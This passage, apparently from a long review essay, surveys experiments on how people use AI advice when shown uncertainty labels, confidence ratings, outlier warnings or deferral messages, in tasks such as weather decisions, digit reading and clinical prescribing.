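The wording could also have affected the result. The 2026 abstract describes aleatoric uncertainty as "randomness in the data" and epistemic uncertainty as "limitations in the model's learned knowledge". A participant who reads that the data are random may conclude that the data are bad and that a system trained on them is worthless, whereas limitations sound more ordinary. But the 2025 abstract attributes epistemic uncertainty to "limited or biased data", and "biased" sounds worse than "random". If participants read something like that, the wording would have made the result less likely.

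Any label containing the word "data" may confuse people in medicine. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026), which concerns predictions for Alzheimer's disease, attributes aleatoric uncertainty to noise in biomarkers and cognitive measures, and epistemic uncertainty partly to gaps in patients' records. A lay reader would probably describe both as problems with the data. An experimenter could test the effect of wording by swapping the names of the two kinds of uncertainty while keeping the explanations and intervals the same.

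People may also forgive missing knowledge more readily than chance because someone can fix it. That would be a good reason to keep an AI system for next year, but a poor reason to follow its estimate today. Or people may assume, as the investors perhaps did, that advice about something random is useless. The house-price tutorial covered how each kind of uncertainty can be reduced, which should have encouraged both beliefs, but participants showed no clear sign of either.

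People dislike unknown odds, which suggests the opposite result, that uncertainty from missing knowledge puts them off more than uncertainty from chance. *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a planned experiment that should test part of this idea but has no results yet. In it, 300 people will estimate the calories in photographed meals, see an AI's estimate and revise their own. Some will read that the AI was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases, and others that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of 100, with no more precise figure available. The average accuracy is the same, so people who care only about expected gains should rely on the AI equally in both groups.

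Nguyen predicts that the range will lower reliance among people who dislike unknown odds and raise it among those who like them. Because these reactions could cancel out in an average, each participant also bets on urns to measure their attitude toward unknown odds. The experiment can detect a shift in the weight of advice of about 0.15 in each direction at the extremes, but Nguyen warns that a null result would not rule out the effect. The range concerns the AI's general track record, so the experiment won't test how people react to missing knowledge about a particular meal.

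### Blankets for alpacas

Some older evidence comes from weather forecasts made by a human scientist, not an AI. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) asked people to play an aid worker who decides each night whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000 from a virtual budget. If the worker sends none and the temperature drops below 32°F, the budget loses $6,000. Sending blankets saves money on average when the chance of such cold exceeds one in six, or about 17%.

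The first experiment had 90 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each forecast showed 20 dots stacked along a temperature scale, each standing for a 5% chance, so participants could count the dots at or below freezing. The 12 forecasts had averages from 31.5 to 37°F, and all had a standard deviation of 2°F. The best policy was to send blankets when the average was below 33.94°F and save the money when it was above. The researchers estimated the temperature at which each participant switched between sending blankets and saving the money.

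Participants first saw the 12 forecasts without a confidence rating. They then saw each one three more times, with a line of text that gave the forecasters' confidence in it as high, medium or low. The instructions explained low confidence with the example of a remote area that the scientists had never forecast and lacked information about.

Without the text, participants took more risk than the best policy allows. With it, they sent blankets at higher temperatures, and the lower the confidence, the higher the temperature. At low confidence they were more cautious than the best policy. The size of the effect varied widely between participants. Compared with forecasts that had no text, low confidence raised the switching temperature by less than 1°F for 46 of the 90 participants, by 1 to 2°F for 19, and by more than 2°F for 17. The remaining eight lowered their switching temperature or gave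 erratic answers.

Even text expressing high confidence made people more cautious than no text, though it ought to reassure them. The order of the task may explain this. The forecasts without text always came first, and participants then read that many factors make temperatures hard to predict. Practice or that reminder could have made them more careful with all the later forecasts. The comparisons among high, medium and low confidence avoid this problem because the researchers mixed those forecasts in random order.

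#### Adding a second kind of spread

In the second experiment, another 90 people saw forecasts with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3°F. The best switching temperatures were 32.97, 33.94 and 34.90°F, because a wider spread puts more of the forecast below freezing. Participants became more cautious as the spread grew. Low confidence also made them more cautious at every spread, but this effect was smaller than in the first experiment. The spread mattered more than confidence.

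Individual responses were also less consistent. At the two smaller spreads, 41% of participants took more risk with low-confidence forecasts than with forecasts that had no text, and at the largest spread 32% did. Participants had 144 decisions to make with two things changing at once, so some may have lost track.

At the end, participants rated high-confidence forecasts as the most trustworthy and low-confidence ones as the least. The spread had almost no effect on these ratings, even though it guided participants' decisions. A survey that measures only trust could therefore miss the effect of a wide interval on decisions.

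Padilla and colleagues caution that the spread was always shown as a picture and the forecaster's confidence always as a line of text. Participants may have reacted more to the spread because it was easier to see, and the format may also have affected their trust ratings. The insurance experiment and the forecast experiments both found a stronger reaction to the more chance-like source, but the difference in format makes it hard to treat the forecast result as support for the insurance result. Moreover, a strong reaction to the spread was correct in the blanket task.

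### Doubt that the forecast leaves out

Low confidence in a forecast for an unfamiliar area is much like an AI's epistemic uncertainty about an unfamiliar input, and more data would help in both cases. But a scientist judges the confidence rating and gives it in words, without calculating it, and the rating may cover doubts that can't be quantified. Padilla and colleagues call it *indirect* uncertainty, a term they take from van der Bles and colleagues for doubts about the quality of the knowledge behind a number. The spread of the dots isn't purely chance either, because the spread of a weather forecast usually includes some missing knowledge.

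In the house-price experiments, the levels divided up a total uncertainty that the interval already showed. Low forecaster confidence adds doubt that the plot leaves out, because it means the plotted dots may themselves be wrong. It can therefore reasonably change a forced choice, whereas a label that only divides a trustworthy total should not.

If missing information about a remote area adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5°F to the plotted 2°F, the total standard deviation is 2.5°F, and the best switching temperature rises from 33.9 to 34.4°F. A rise of 2°F would make sense only if the total were about twice the plotted spread. Padilla and colleagues used a benchmark policy that treats the plotted forecast as exactly right, whatever the forecaster's confidence. Participants who seemed too cautious at low confidence may therefore have been reasonable, but we can't tell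 how reasonable without knowing how much error "low" stands for.

### Cutting the power in high winds

The blanket experiments suggest that low confidence makes people cautious, but a larger follow-up points to a different conclusion. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 923 people in total. The forecasters were again human. Participants played a grid operator who must switch off a circuit if the wind is likely to exceed 50 mph and start a fire. They saw a line chart with a band for the coming hour's wind speed. In the first experiment, which had 296 participants, some charts had a caption giving the forecasters' confidence as low or high.

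The low-confidence caption made people more likely to switch off the circuit when the forecast gave a 25% chance of dangerous wind, but less likely when it gave a 50% or 75% chance. Fygenson and colleagues conclude that low confidence made participants less certain about which action the forecast warranted.

Participants earned 5 cents for a correct decision, paid 2 cents whenever they switched the circuit off, and lost 10 cents if they left it on in dangerous wind. Switching off therefore earned more on average when the chance of dangerous wind exceeded 35%.

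| Chance of dangerous wind | Average gain from leaving on | Average gain from switching off | Effect of the low-confidence caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 cents | −0.75 cents | more people switched off |
| 50% | −2.5 cents | 0.5 cents | fewer people switched off |
| 75% | −6.25 cents | 1.75 cents | fewer people switched off |

The caption moved people towards the worse option at all three levels. The outcomes followed the plotted percentages, apparently regardless of the caption, so ignoring it would have been the best strategy. Participants could not have known that, and a real forecaster's doubts might well be informative. But even then, their reaction is hard to defend. If low confidence means a wider spread around the same central forecast, it pulls every probability towards 50%. With roughly normal errors, the spread would have to grow by 75% before switching off became the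 better choice at the 25% level. At 50% and 75%, switching off would remain the better choice however much the spread grew.

People might instead have discounted a doubtful forecast and relied on their belief that dangerous winds are rare. That would explain why they left the circuit on at 50% and 75%, but then they should also have left it on at 25%. Indecision fits the pattern better than either explanation.

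The same pattern could have gone undetected in the blanket experiments. In the first one, the statistical model allowed confidence to shift the temperature at which people switched, but not to make the switch more gradual. Padilla and colleagues noticed that decisions varied more at low confidence. Their advice to state forecasters' confidence whenever possible relies on the assumption that doing so improves decisions, which the wind experiment gives some reason to doubt.

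A caption stating high confidence mostly made no difference compared with no caption, except when dangerous wind was almost certain. People seem to assume that a forecaster who doesn't state a confidence level is confident. If so, a display that warns only about doubtful cases would lose little by leaving the others unmarked. But if the system can't detect which cases are doubtful, users would assume it is confident about those too.

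The other two experiments added a medium confidence level and replaced or supplemented the text with blurred, transparent or coloured symbols, or with similar effects on the forecast band. Most versions changed decisions in much the same way as text. Transparent symbols and a dark "fog" around the band had a larger effect than the others when the chance of dangerous wind was 5% or 25%, and a smaller one at 50% and 75%. The effect of medium confidence on decisions did not differ consistently from that of high confidence, so a third level may add clutter and little information.

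Participants found the red, yellow and green versions a good match for both uncertainty and danger. A user might therefore take a red mark for an uncertain forecast as a warning of dangerous wind.

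## Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs that carry no label

A label adds little if users can already see why a case is hard. A postal clerk who struggles to tell whether a smudged digit is a 4 or a 9 can guess that an AI will struggle too. An input that is unfamiliar to the AI may give her no such hint. For example, an AI that learned only from American handwriting may misread a 7 with a bar through it, as many Europeans write it, even though the clerk reads it at a glance.

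People should therefore be able to use their own sense of difficulty to notice ambiguity, but not gaps in what the AI has learned. If that is right, labels are most useful for inputs unfamiliar to the AI, which developers try to catch with novelty rejection. Several experiments that gave people no label partly test this idea.

### Smudged digits and mixed reviews

In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) ran two online experiments in which each participant classified a single item. In one, 659 people identified a handwritten digit. In the other, 665 people judged whether a Yelp review was good, average or bad. Everyone saw the AI's answer, which was wrong for half of the items, and most also saw an explanation, but nobody saw how uncertain the AI was.

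The researchers had sorted the items by how hard they were for people and by whether the AI was uncertain about them. An item counted as hard if participants in a preliminary study, about 30 per dataset, often got it wrong. Many of the hard digits had missing strokes or looked like two digits at once. To find the items the AI was uncertain about, the researchers ran its network repeatedly, as in the second house-price experiment.

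After answering, participants said whether they were "very confident" or "not very confident". Those who had seen an explanation also judged the AI's confidence in the same terms. If people can sense uncertainty unaided, more of them should choose "not very confident" for the uncertain items:

| "Not very confident" | Low-uncertainty items | High-uncertainty items | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
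| Own answer, digits | 15.4% | 34.5% | 19.1 |
| Own answer, reviews | 12.8% | 14.0% | 1.2 |
| AI's answer, digits | 15.7% | 22.2% | 6.5 |
| AI's answer, reviews | 14.2% | 21.7% | 7.5 |

The first two rows sort items by how hard they were for people, and the last two by how uncertain the AI was. The digit results fit the expected asymmetry, since people noticed hard digits much more often than they noticed an uncertain AI. Even so, about two thirds of those who saw a hard digit were very confident. The review results don't fit it, because people felt almost as sure about the hard reviews as about the easy ones. Of the 284 people who were very confident about a hard review, 211 were wrong.

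The way the researchers chose the hard items may explain this. A review that most people get wrong may mislead them without seeming ambiguous, for example if a customer complains at length and then gives four stars. A smudge is visible on the page, but other kinds of chance, such as the variation in house prices, can't be seen in the input. A label that attributes uncertainty to chance could therefore still give users information that the input doesn't.

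The last two rows show that people barely noticed when the AI was uncertain. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference for digits could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.07), and the difference for reviews is only just significant (p ≈ 0.04). Cau and colleagues conclude that the AI's answer and explanation may not be enough to reveal its uncertainty.

These items weren't necessarily unfamiliar, however. Cau and colleagues call the AI's uncertainty epistemic but describe their score as the entropy of predictions from repeated runs. If they mean the entropy of the averaged prediction, the score measures total uncertainty, and a smudge would raise it too. The six digits that were easy for people but hard for the AI are the most informative for this question, but the published regressions don't analyse them separately.

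### Doubt and agreement

Even if people notice that an item is hard, they may not use the AI's advice any better. For reviews, Cau and colleagues found that the odds of participants agreeing with the AI were about 1.8 times higher on easy items than on hard ones. They had expected more agreement on hard items, because participants would need more help. Participants also showed no sign of telling good advice from bad, since they agreed with wrong answers about as often as with right ones (p = 0.85).

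For digits, the difficulty of the item made no significant difference to agreement (p = 0.35), but little can be concluded from this average. Half the AI's answers were wrong, so people who ignore the AI and read a clear digit themselves will agree with it half the time, accepting every right answer and rejecting every wrong one. People who can't read a smudged digit and toss a coin over whether to follow the AI will also agree half the time. Participants agreed far more often with the AI's correct answers on digits, which could mean that they judged the advice well or just that they could read most of the digits themselves.

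Explanations seemed to make the problem worse by raising agreement with the AI when it was uncertain. For digits, the odds of agreement were about 3.7 times higher when people saw similar examples from the training data than when they saw no explanation, and about 5.3 times higher when they saw a picture that highlighted the important strokes. For reviews, all three types of explanation raised agreement, with odds ratios between 2.7 and 5.1. Adding an explanation without a measure of uncertainty may therefore increase reliance in the cases that call for caution.

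This result needs replication with more items. For digits, each type of explanation had its own images, with only two for each combination of human difficulty and AI uncertainty. The AI got one of the two right and the other wrong. A difference between two types of explanation could therefore come from differences between a few images. Cau and colleagues recommend that interfaces show the AI's uncertainty, but they didn't test such a display.

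### Noisy pictures, with and without the AI's confidence

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, tested a display of the AI's confidence. They had 135 people on Mechanical Turk each sort 192 pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. The researchers distorted the pictures with eight levels of noise, from none to severe. Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's advice and gave a final answer. They learned the correct answer after every picture.

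Of the participants, 69 saw only the AI's top answer as advice. The other 66 saw all 16 categories in shades of green, with darker shades for answers the AI was more confident in. Both groups changed their answers more often when the picture was noisier, and less often when they were confident in their first answer. Their own sense of difficulty therefore affected what they did, even when they couldn't see how confident the AI was.

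Each participant worked with one of three networks. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues chose them for their accuracy, but the networks also differed in how much they had learned about noisy pictures:

| Network's accuracy | Training on noisy pictures | Effect of showing confidence on odds of a correct final answer | Effect on odds of changing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | none | −23% | +56% |
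| About equal | a tenth of one pass through the data | not significant | +41% |
| Better than people | ten passes | +14% | −30% |

If 70% of final answers would be correct without the display, adding it would lower accuracy to about 64% with the network that handled noisy pictures worst and raise it to about 73% with the one that handled them best. The display made people change their answers more often when they worked with the worst network and less often with the best.

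Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst network's confidence misled people because it was badly calibrated. The noise made the pictures unfamiliar to this network as well as ambiguous, and its confidence was an especially poor guide to how often it was right. If a confidence figure is unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, showing it alone can't replace a warning about them.

The experiment can't separate calibration from accuracy. The display also showed the AI's second and third choices, which the simpler version didn't, so someone who changed an answer may have adopted one of those. Each combination of network and display had only 20 to 24 people. The published analysis mentions adjusting only for noise. If it ignored differences between participants, the results are less certain than they look.

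### When ease offers no protection

People don't always trust themselves enough to overrule an AI when it is wrong, even on cases they find easy. The clerk who recognises a barred 7 doesn't need advice, but may still follow it. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports an experiment in which 175 adults compared the sizes of large crowds and identified similar-looking animals. They trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks that they usually got right, and those who knew a lot about machine learning did so too.

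Experience with easy cases may make this worse. Lu and Yin (2021) found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that people who get little feedback judge a model by whether it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. The clerk may come to trust the AI after seeing it read hundreds of ordinary digits correctly, even though she can't tell from those digits how it reads barred 7s.

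### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

Researchers can create unfamiliar inputs by withholding one kind of case from the training data. *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on a model when the mix of inputs changes, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) studied the same question in three tasks, with 1,296 participants in each.

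In the first task, participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, and in the second, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The AI was trained only on defendants aged at least 25 in the first task and 26 in the second, so younger defendants were unfamiliar to it. In the third task, participants read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options. The AI was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were unfamiliar.

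Liu and colleagues compared six versions of a task in which each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. In one version, people worked without AI. In two, they saw the AI's answers and explanations during training but not afterwards. In the other three, they saw them during both training and the task, and some people could change a feature, such as the defendant's age, to see how the prediction changed. None of the versions included a warning about unfamiliar cases.

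These are the percentages of correct answers for people without the AI and for the AI alone:

| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation before trial | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On familiar cases, the AI alone beat people who had its help in every version of every task. On unfamiliar biographies it still beat them, but by less. On unfamiliar defendants the two did about equally well, and people with the AI's help did not do significantly better than the AI alone in any version. The gap narrowed largely because the AI did worse on unfamiliar cases.

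#### Did people rely less on it?

People agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar defendants than on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants seemed to recognise when the AI was more likely to be wrong. But in both defendant tasks, agreement also fell significantly among people who had never seen the AI's answers. These people could only match the AI by coincidence, so the drop in their agreement can't reflect lower reliance. It could mean that people and the AI judge young defendants by different patterns.

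The reoffending task makes the suggestion even less convincing. Agreement fell significantly in all but two versions, and in both exceptions participants saw the AI's answers during the task. If participants had noticed that the cases were beyond the AI's competence, the drop should have been clearest when they could see its answers. To measure reliance properly, researchers would have to ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, as Tejeda Lemus and colleagues did.

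For biographies, agreement was generally slightly higher on the unfamiliar cases, but the increase was significant only in the version where people saw the AI's answers with a fixed explanation. Liu and colleagues think people found the short texts too brief to judge confidently, so they turned to the AI. This fits the expected asymmetry, since participants responded to their own difficulty and not to the AI's lack of experience with short texts. Participants also agreed with wrong answers on short biographies more often when they could see those answers on the screen.

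Using the AI was still reasonable, because it was more accurate than people working alone. For short biographies, its lead over people shrank from 20.6 points to 8.2. An unfamiliar input is a reason to give the AI's advice less weight than usual, but not necessarily less than one's own judgment.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of missing knowledge. People hadn't learned from the AI's training data, yet their accuracy fell by about 5 points on young defendants, so young defendants may be harder to predict. A short biography gives less evidence of a person's profession, which would limit any model. Part of the AI's decline may therefore be aleatoric. None of the three tasks included many cases like the barred 7, which people read easily and the AI gets wrong.

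In the two defendant tasks, participants found the AI's help more useful when they could change the inputs and see how its predictions changed. But their decisions were no more accurate, and they agreed with wrong answers no less often.

### Telling people that a case is unusual

More recent experiments did warn people about unfamiliar cases, with better results. In *Warnings and Endorsements* (2024), DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked people to adjust an AI's numerical predictions. The predictions needed larger corrections on *outliers*, cases unlike the training data, than on *inliers*, which resemble it, but people's adjustments were too similar for both.

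Suppose an AI that learned mostly from rural sales undervalues city houses by 100,000 dollars and rural ones by 10,000. A user who adds 55,000 to every estimate will be wrong by 45,000 each time. If she valued only one kind of house, she could settle on a suitable correction. In the first experiment by DiSorbo and colleagues, people who saw a mixture of outliers and inliers deviated from the best possible prediction by 143% to 176% more, on average, than people who saw only one kind.

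As in the demand-forecasting experiment, people had some ability to improve on the algorithm but didn't concentrate their corrections where they were needed.

In a second experiment, a warning alerted participants when a case's feature values made it an outlier, and an *endorsement* did so when they made it an inlier. The warning reduced the average deviation from the best prediction by 35%, the endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%. In the house example, these reductions would lower the $45,000 error to about $29,000, $32,000 and $23,000.

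*Warnings and Endorsements* reports that the warning led people to differentiate more between inliers and outliers, so it did more than lower their reliance on the AI. If it had made them distrust the AI in general, they would also have made larger adjustments to the inliers, where small ones were best. The endorsement also worked, which supports this interpretation because it marks the cases in which people should adjust less. No comparable evidence exists for the decomposed display in the house-price experiment.

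Marking the familiar cases with an endorsement added to the benefit of the warning here, even though the wind-forecast experiment suggested that people treat an unmarked forecast much like a confident one. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but designers shouldn't assume that users will read the absence of a warning as an endorsement.

The messages also worked in a third experiment on cases that DiSorbo and colleagues call "fringeliers", whose features lie just outside the range of the training data. A range check is easy to build and doesn't require the system to estimate its epistemic uncertainty, but it can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, a small house in a rich area would get an endorsement if its size and the neighbourhood income were each within the training range.

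The benefit also depends on whether users know how to correct the AI. In these experiments, a larger adjustment was the right response to an outlier. But a house buyer who learns that a case is unusual may not know whether the AI's estimate is too high or too low. A larger adjustment in the wrong direction would make her final estimate worse, so she might do better to ask a local agent.

These results support warning people about unfamiliar inputs, but they don't show whether the warning has to name the source of the uncertainty. The comparison group saw no such message, and a general warning that the prediction was unreliable might have worked as well if it appeared on the same cases. An experimenter could test this by marking the same outliers as "unlike the training data" for one group and as "uncertain" for another. Adding ambiguous cases that deserve no larger adjustment would make the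 test more informative, because only the first group could tell them apart from the outliers.

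## What clinicians want when a prescribing system hands over a case

People who saw the outlier warnings could still see the AI's prediction and correct it. A system that hands a case over to a person can also hide its prediction, and its designers must then decide what to show instead. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs, three quarters of them physicians, about this choice.

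The survey was about AI systems that issue prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. H.R. 238, a bill in the US Congress, would let an AI qualify as a prescriber, and Utah has a pilot in which an AI agent processes renewals for 192 drugs. More than 83% of the clinicians surveyed opposed using such systems for new prescriptions, and 67% would not permit AI to prescribe at all unless it passed low-confidence cases to a clinician.

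### Several good drugs, or too few similar patients

The clinicians read that an AI agent had escalated a new prescription to them because it had low confidence in its decision. In Scenario A, its confidence was low because several drugs were clinically defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour one. In Scenario B, it was low because few patients in the training data had a similar profile. LaRocco and colleagues treat the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic, but they kept both terms out of the survey.

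The first question was whether the two scenarios differed enough to change how the clinician would approach the review. Among those who answered, 59.8% thought each scenario called for a fundamentally different approach, and 9.8% considered the differences minor. Another 22.7% would have reviewed both cases in the same way, and the remaining 7.6% didn't know.

The clinicians then chose what the screen should show in each scenario: the AI's final decision, with or without a note that confidence was low; a summary of competing drugs with a relative confidence value for each; or only the patient's clinical data, which amounts to the AI abstaining.

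| Preferred screen | Scenario A: several defensible drugs | Scenario B: few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Anything else, or unsure | 13.7% | 16.2% |

Abstention was the most popular choice in Scenario B, but it did not get a majority. Some clinicians wrote that they would like both the options and the abstention.

Each clinician answered for both scenarios, so the two columns aren't independent samples. LaRocco and colleagues therefore used McNemar's test, which sets aside everyone who gave the same answer twice and checks whether the rest switched in one direction more than the other. The percentages mean that about 20 clinicians chose abstention in Scenario A and 61 in Scenario B. Even if all 20 had abandoned it in Scenario B, giving 61 switches towards abstention and 20 away from it, chance would produce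 such an uneven split less than once in 10,000 tries.

The researchers ran this test once for abstention and once for competing options, so they used the Holm–Bonferroni method to correct for the added chance of a false positive. With two tests, the smaller p-value must be below 0.025 and the larger below 0.05. Both were below 0.001, so the shift in preferences is very unlikely to be a fluke.

The cause of the shift is less clear. The description of Scenario A includes the phrase "multiple drug options", and the most popular answer was a summary of "competing drug options", so some clinicians may have matched the words. Clinicians also chose their screens right after being asked whether the scenarios were meaningfully different, which may have encouraged them to answer differently for each. General distrust of AI can't explain the shift, because it would have raised abstention in both scenarios.

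The uncertainty in Scenario A isn't clearly due to chance either. If nobody has compared the drugs in a proper trial, neither the clinician nor the AI knows which is better, but a trial could settle it. In Scenario B, the AI may lack knowledge that the clinician has, since a clinician could have treated many such patients. The answers may reflect whether the clinician shares the AI's gap in knowledge more than whether the uncertainty comes from chance or missing knowledge.

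The survey measured stated preferences using one pair of scenarios, and most respondents came from a single university hospital system. It had no scenario in which the AI escalated a case without giving a reason, so it can't show whether clinicians value being told the source of the uncertainty at all.

### The case for hiding the recommendation

LaRocco and colleagues argue that in cases like Scenario B, where the patient is unlike those in the training data, a system should show no recommendation rather than rely on the clinician to discount it. Nobody has validated the model's output for such a patient, but the clinician may follow it anyway because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. By contrast, when several drugs are defensible, a summary of them draws on real data and leaves the judgment to the clinician.

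One objection is that the clinician loses whatever partial information the model has. A model that has seen few similar patients may still have learned something useful about the drugs, so its advice may deserve some weight, as it did for the short biographies in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

A clinician who weighed all information correctly would never expect to do worse by seeing more of it. Withholding a poor recommendation therefore makes sense only if clinicians would give it too much weight, and if this would do more harm than the recommendation does good. The survey can't show whether both conditions hold, so they would need to be tested separately.

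The answer options also make the clinicians' view hard to interpret. The option for a summary of competing drugs included confidence values, which are probably the least trustworthy part of the output for an unfamiliar patient. Clinicians who wanted a list of candidate drugs without those values had to write that in.

### Deferred photographs from the Serengeti

An earlier paper, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), measured what people gain or lose by seeing the AI's prediction. In its experiment, 198 online participants judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras contained an animal. Many such photographs are hard to judge because the animal is distant, camouflaged or partly out of view. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs because its score fell in a range where a person was more likely to be right.

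Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the published averages. Overall, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 3 points and showing the prediction lowered it by 2.4. Both effects were statistically significant.

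The prediction did harm because people followed it more when it was wrong. Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. Bondi and colleagues attribute this to people and the AI tending to err on the same photographs. Participants already agreed with most of the AI's correct answers, so they had more opportunity to change their minds when it was wrong.

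These two effects give a rough test for when partial information is worth showing. If people always reacted this way, showing the prediction would help only when the AI was right on more than about 63% of deferred photographs. The researchers had selected photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. In their full set of deferred photographs it was right on 57.7%, so hiding the prediction would still have been better, but by less than one point. A designer who knows how often a system's deferred predictions are right could make the same comparison, although the threshold will differ from task to task.

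The photographs were hard for people too, so they resemble ambiguous inputs more than unfamiliar ones. A clinician who knows the kind of patient that the AI has rarely seen should be better at spotting bad advice, so it would mislead her less, but she would also need the advice less.

The benefit of mentioning the deferral is harder to explain. The AI had deferred on every photograph, so the note didn't distinguish the difficult ones. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but did not measure effort. If they are right, a note that a case is hard may be enough to help, whatever the source of the difficulty. They also warn that their specific results are unlikely to hold across other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

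### Missed treatments after a deferral

A later study found that a deferral message can itself cause harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients described in written cases. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these. The AI scored each cause separately.

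The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every score. For the other, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the scores likely to do harm. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong score, and they added enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those hidden. For the conditions with such scores, the results were:

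| | No AI | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that they gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the scores were hidden, clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as they did without AI, but they missed as many needed treatments as they did when shown the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral on heart failure as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The causes with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. Jabbour and colleagues point out that, for these patients, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

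This possible misreading occurred even though clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm, before continuing, that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should judge for themselves. Missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also differed in age and profession.

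The other figures also call for some caution. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison with them. The published tests compare each AI group with those first cases, not the AI groups with each other, so there is no p-value for the difference between 50% and 55%. The drop from 62% to 55% was not significant.

Even so, the result raises a concern about the proposal to withhold recommendations. A prescribing system that scored some drugs and left others blank would create much the same situation, and a clinician might read a blank as advice against the drug. The system might prevent this by giving a reason unrelated to the drug's merits, such as "My training data contain few patients like this one." Jabbour and colleagues gave no reason for any deferral, so their study can't show whether giving one would help.

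### Reasons for and against

A system can also hand over a case with arguments about the diagnosis. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, call this *guided deferral*. They built a language model that processes reports of spinal scans and classifies whether a patient has a narrowing at a given level of the spine. When it defers a case, it provides the top reason for the diagnosis, the top reason against it, a conclusion and a probability.

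In a pilot, 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialise in spinal disorders judged the 30 cases on which the model was least certain. They answered first, and if they disagreed with the model, they saw the guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answer depended on whether the model was right (p < 0.01), so they weren't just deferring to it.

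This seems to contradict the Serengeti result, but the procedures differed. Participants in the pilot committed to an answer before seeing the model's, which may protect against automation bias. They also got reasons they could check against the report, while the people judging photographs got only a verdict. Strong and colleagues had no group that saw only the probability, so we can't separate these explanations. They also didn't test unfamiliar inputs, because the reports came from the same collection as the training data.

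For Scenario B, the pilot suggests a compromise that the survey didn't offer. The clinician could review the clinical data and choose a drug before seeing the model's candidates and the reasons for each. She would still get the partial information, with less risk of anchoring on it. The system could also decide case by case whether guidance will help. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, report 97.5% accuracy for such a system on chest X-rays, compared with 92.3% for radiologists who always had guidance. However, they calculated this from existing readings, and nobody used the system.

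### Effects on the next case

When a prescribing system gives no recommendation on one case, that may change how a clinician responds to its recommendations on others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this effect with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI gave advice on six decisions and displayed "No advice available." on two that the researchers picked at random. The other group always got advice. Both groups received good advice on the last two decisions.

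Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% of those who had experienced abstention accepted the later advice, compared with 38.2% of those who had not. Among the rest, 68.1% accepted it after abstention and 73.4% without it, a difference that was not significant. Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who consider themselves experts find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgment, and that abstention gives them a break.

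Another possible reason is that the first group got no advice on two decisions, while the AI told the second group to switch to an equally good option on two of theirs. Self-rated experts who had already chosen well may have found this irritating and discounted the AI's later advice.

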